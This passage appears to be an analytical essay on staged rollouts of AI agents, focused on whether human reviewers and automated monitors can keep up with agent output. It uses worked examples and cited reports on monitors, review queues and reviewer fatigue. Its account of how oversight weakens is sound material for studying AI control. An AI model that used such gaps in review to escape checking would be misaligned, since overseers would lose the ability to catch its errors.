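| Shows how much work the agents create | The pilot's users, tasks and reviewers resemble the later ones |
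| Gives time to add reviewers or improve the agent | The company uses the time, and the stage lasts long enough to hire or fix |
| Allows the company to go back | People can still do the work without the agent, and someone has the power to withdraw it |

The first of these is the most secure, as long as the company also limits permissions, because even twenty developers are too many if any one of their agents can delete the customer database.

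The other three work together, because reversing the rollout is the remedy for a wrong estimate. To illustrate with invented percentages and independent steps, suppose that releasing the agent to everyone at once would certainly overload the reviewers. If the pilot has a 70% chance of revealing this and the company has a 70% chance of acting on the warning, the overload is prevented 49% of the time. If the company can also reverse the rollout in time in 70% of the remaining cases, it prevents or quickly ends the overload about 85% of the time. If reversing has become so difficult that it works in only 20% of those cases, the figure falls to 59%. This suggests that a company with a poor estimate can still limit overload if it can reverse the rollout in time.

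Most of the objections below are reasons to expect the pilot's estimate to be too low. A low estimate is usually still better than none, and a company that releases an agent to everyone at once has none. Staging is worse only if it creates false confidence. For example, a company that would have hired plenty of reviewers for a full launch might hire too few after a smooth pilot.

### Early users and tasks are not typical

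Almost half of the agent activity in Anthropic's data is software engineering, where people can check results fairly easily. A company that starts with coding agents and then gives agents to its lawyers should expect each review to take longer.

The people in the pilot also differ from those in the full rollout. Suppose 16 of the pilot's 20 developers are enthusiasts who spend 15 minutes supervising each task, while the other four spend 30. The pilot's average is 18 minutes. If only a fifth of the whole company are enthusiasts, the average after the full rollout will be 27 minutes, which is 50% higher.

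A company can correct for this by picking the first users at random, or by including some from every group and weighting the results by each group's real size, as in the calculation above. Four people give only a rough figure for the larger group, so the pilot should include more people from that group. This correction works for the company's existing staff and tasks but not for tasks that people invent once they have the agent, which is a reason to treat each new type of task as a separate stage.

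### Reviewers pay more attention during a pilot

Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, accepts that reading every output early in a deployment is how people learn what the agent does. He thinks the trouble comes later, when approval is routine and volume is up. This is a commentator's judgement, but it fits the fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers over long sessions.

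Fading attention is a particular problem for a stage gate because it makes the review load look lighter. If reviewers spend six minutes per case in the pilot and four minutes six months later, the load per case has fallen by a third, and a gate based on reviewer hours would let the company send them 50% more cases. But if they also catch only 70% of errors, down from 90% in the pilot, their miss rate has tripled, and with the extra cases they would miss 4.5 times as many errors.

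The cases may also get harder. Thoughtworks' *Beyond the quick-win* describes a customer service chatbot with excellent figures in its first week. Two months later, it handles the easy questions, while staff spend all day on the difficult ones, get tired and take longer over each. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, gives this as an illustration, without data, but if the effect exists, a four-week pilot would miss it.

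A company can answer part of this objection by testing its pilot reviewers for a few afternoons with as many cases as they would get in the next stage, including some with planted errors. To catch slower changes, such as boredom, it has to repeat the test after it expands the rollout. Reviewers might also improve with practice, in which case the pilot would overstate the load. There isn't enough evidence on people who supervise agents to say which effect is larger.

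### Some surges appear only at scale

Waymo's confirmation checks worked in smaller outages and failed when a blackout affected much of San Francisco. Pilots are short, so they can easily miss such an event. If a fault that stops every agent happens about once every 200 days, a 30-day pilot has a 14% chance of including one.

Even then, the pilot may not show the problem. If five people are watching 20 agents and all 20 ask for help at once, the team can clear the queue in 16 minutes, at four minutes per answer. With 200 agents, the same five people would need nearly three hours, not counting ordinary requests.

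Instead of waiting for a fault, the company can cut off the agents' access to a server, time the recovery, and calculate what would happen with more agents and the planned number of reviewers. A drill like this covers only the causes that someone has thought of. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures emerge from interactions between agents, including interactions across organisations that no single company can control. Spare reviewer capacity helps with failures the drill didn't cover, so the company should keep some even after a successful drill.

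### Gates often leave out the reviewers

According to Mitchell and colleagues, developers largely measure an agent's success by task outcomes such as speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as a separate matter. A staged rollout can then pass the checks at every stage even as its reviewers get worse at overseeing the agent.

Measures designed for oversight can have the same gap. In September 2026, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic proposed measures that AI companies could publish: how much agent activity is monitored, how long a review takes and how often agents are flagged. A company could score well on all three even if its reviewers approved nearly everything. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research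 is keeping pace as that research accelerates, and they propose metrics to track this.

This objection is about how companies write their gates, which they can improve. Chatrath and colleagues designed READY to assess an agent and its reviewers as a pair. They cite a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone, so a company can't assume that adding a reviewer to a good agent improves the result. It can find out by running tests with planted errors and correct cases, so this objection is probably the easiest to meet.

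### Autonomy grows between the official stages

Users give agents more autonomy without waiting for the next release stage. Experienced Claude Code users run about twice the share of sessions on full auto-approval that new users do. The Decoder reports that the 99.9th percentile of turn length also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so a company that repeated its checks only after a model change would have missed it. However, the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so most supervision may have changed little.

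Managers have a financial reason to loosen oversight. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times article by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one AI agent for banking customer service, and computing 20 to 25%. Halving the human review would therefore save more than a third of the variable cost, about three times as much as halving the computing bill. The article argues for matching review to risk, which could make such a cut safe, but a manager under pressure could make the same cut without considering the risk.

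Competition may then make it hard to go back. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down. This is at most indirect evidence that companies find it hard to slow down alone, because Amodei made his call while METR was still doing its assessment, which left little time for the call to have any effect, and because METR measured research, not the rollout of an agent. A more ordinary obstacle is that, after a year with the agent, the people who used to do the work may have left or taken other jobs.

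A company can enforce a stage in software by capping how long agents run, how many run at once and which actions users may approve in advance. It can also treat a large rise in agent hours as a new stage, even if nobody announced one. But strict caps can backfire. *VeriWeave Govern* notes that teams that find controls unworkable may bypass them or approve actions mechanically. Companies can also reverse a stage, as OpenAI did when it paused its long-running model, though only a limited group of employees had access to it. Reversal is probably easiest when so few people have access, so a company has good reason to look hard for trouble in the first stage.

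This seems the most serious of the five objections. Better measurement addresses much of the other four, but here the company may not want to act even on accurate figures.

### Several rollouts can share the same reviewers

The argument so far has assumed one agent and one team, but several departments may start rollouts that depend on the same security or legal staff. Suppose a company has ten such reviewers, who can each give four hours a day, or 40 hours in all, and each department is allowed to widen its rollout if its own projected load is at most 20 hours a day, half the total.

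| Rollout | Projected load per day | Its own gate |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 18 hours | Pass |
| Customer service agent | 15 hours | Pass |
| Invoice agent | 12 hours | Pass |
| All three | 45 hours | None |

Any two of these rollouts fit within the team's 40 hours a day. All three together exceed that limit by five hours a day, even though each department followed its rule. After 20 working days the backlog is 100 hours, or two and a half days' work for the whole team. The last department to widen its rollout will probably get the blame, even if its agent creates the least work.

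The company can prevent this with one shared record of reviewer hours. Before a department widens its release, it reserves the hours that the next stage will need. If too few hours are left, it can't widen the release.

This record needs to show how much the load varies as well as its average. Suppose the company trims the three rollouts to a total of 30 hours a day, and the load from each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of four hours. If the loads vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of 4 × √3, or about seven hours, and exceeds the team's 40-hour capacity about one day in 13. If all three agents use the same model and their loads rise and fall together, the standard deviation is 12 hours and the team is over capacity one day in five. Sharing reviewers therefore smooths out the load only when the rollouts have their busy days at different times.

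### How fast organisations are expanding

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among those at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% about ten months earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The 40% figure comes from 595 people, so its margin of error is about four percentage points, too small to explain the rise.

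The survey doesn't show whether these companies used stage gates or how their reviewers coped, but it hints that senior staff feel less of the strain. Among middle managers and staff without management duties, 47% reported at least one negative effect of using AI at work, from a list including mental fatigue and being overwhelmed by the volume of AI output, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. If the people who decide on expansion feel less strain than the people who check the work, they may think a rollout is going better than it is. Tara Balakrishnan, an associate partner at McKinsey who worked on the survey, thinks organisations are increasingly limited by their ability to absorb change. McKinsey sells help with such change, but her view fits the slow growth in review capacity at the software firm that He and colleagues studied.

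In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An automated monitor checked every action before it was carried out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or roughly 700 a day. A second system examined activity afterwards. Each week it flagged about 100,000 session records for further automated review, which passed about 50 to people.

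At 25 minutes each, those 50 cases take about 21 hours a week, a part-time job for one person. Anthropic would need more than 200 full-time reviewers to read all 100,000 flagged records at five minutes each, so automated review has kept this queue small. But the 50 are the highest-priority cases, so their number may partly reflect how many Anthropic chose to have people read. We can't tell from it how many of the other 99,950 a person should have read.

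The queue also leaves out the employees who work with the agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the agents staff used interactively ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If these agents each made one four-minute request every two hours, as in the earlier queueing example, handling their questions and approvals would take 12 minutes of every hour worked, not counting time spent reviewing results. Employees have responded by building monitoring tools and managing agents that manage other agents. Neely reports that the share of agent sessions spent on such work rose from 10% to 22% in six months.

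Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Neely objects that this counts someone going home for the night as a delay, so the figure probably overstates the shortage of attention. Still, a gate that tracked only the central queue would have shown almost no load, even though employees lacked time to read their agents' work.

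The speed of change also matters. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads, under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. A company that reviewed its rollout every three months would have had two chances to notice such an increase.

### Three rules for deciding when to expand

A company can expand an agent's release on fixed dates, when the agent performs well enough, or when its reviewers perform well enough. To compare these rules, this section uses an example rollout with invented figures. Five reviewers can check 200 results a day. The number of users stays the same for 12 weeks, but they give the agent more and more work.

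| | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the agent's results that are wrong | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Results that arrive for review each day | 150 | 210 | 240 |
| Results that people review each day | 150 | 200 | 200 |
| Daily growth of the backlog | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Errors that reviewers miss each day | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| **Calendar:** double the users every four weeks | Widen | Widen | Widen |
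| **Agent:** double them if under 8% of results are wrong | Hold | Widen | Widen |
| **Reviewers:** double them if reviewers catch 85% and the next stage leaves a quarter of capacity free | Hold | Hold | Cut back |

The agent's error rate halves, but reviewers miss more than twice as many errors because they have more to check and check it less well. The case for expansion under the agent rule is therefore strongest just as oversight is failing. If the company doubles the users in week 12, 480 results arrive each day for a team that can review 200. Four weeks later, the backlog of unread results has grown by 5,600, which is 28 days' work.

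The reviewer rule prevents the company from expanding the release even in week 4, when everything looks fine. Doubling the users would bring 300 results a day, and the company would need enough reviewers for 400 to keep a quarter of their capacity free. It must hire more reviewers or send fewer results for review before it adds users. By week 12, the rule requires the company to cut the load to around 150 results a day, the level at which reviewers last did well, although their attention may not recover immediately.

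The free quarter comes from the size of the surge that the company wants to survive. If a shared fault could add *B* results, the team can review *C* a day and the company wants to clear the surge within *T* days, then

highest safe utilisation = 1 − *B* / (*C* × *T*).

With a surge of 100 extra results, a capacity of 200 and two days to recover, the figure is 1 − 100/(200 × 2), or 75%. If doubling the number of users also doubles the surge, the company needs twice the capacity to stay at 75%.

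The reviewer rule is slower and costs more, since the company has to run planted-error tests and pay for reviewer time that goes unused on most days. The other rules are also still needed. A minimum length for each stage gives slow effects time to appear, and an agent that makes many serious mistakes shouldn't spread just because its reviewers have time to catch them.

The agent's improvement can also help decide what people need to check. In week 12 the agent produces 12 wrong results a day. If reviewers eventually checked everything and caught 60% of the errors, they would miss 4.8 a day. Suppose the company instead sends them only the half of the results in which the agent states the least confidence, and that half contains 80% of the errors. If the lighter load brings reviewers back to catching 90%, they miss about one error a day, and another 2.4 are in results that nobody reads. In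 total, about 3.4 errors a day get through instead of 4.8, and reviewers do half the work. But if the confidence scores are no better than chance, 6.6 get through. The change reduces the number of missed errors only if the reviewed half contains more than two-thirds of them, which the company can check on past cases before it relies on the scores.
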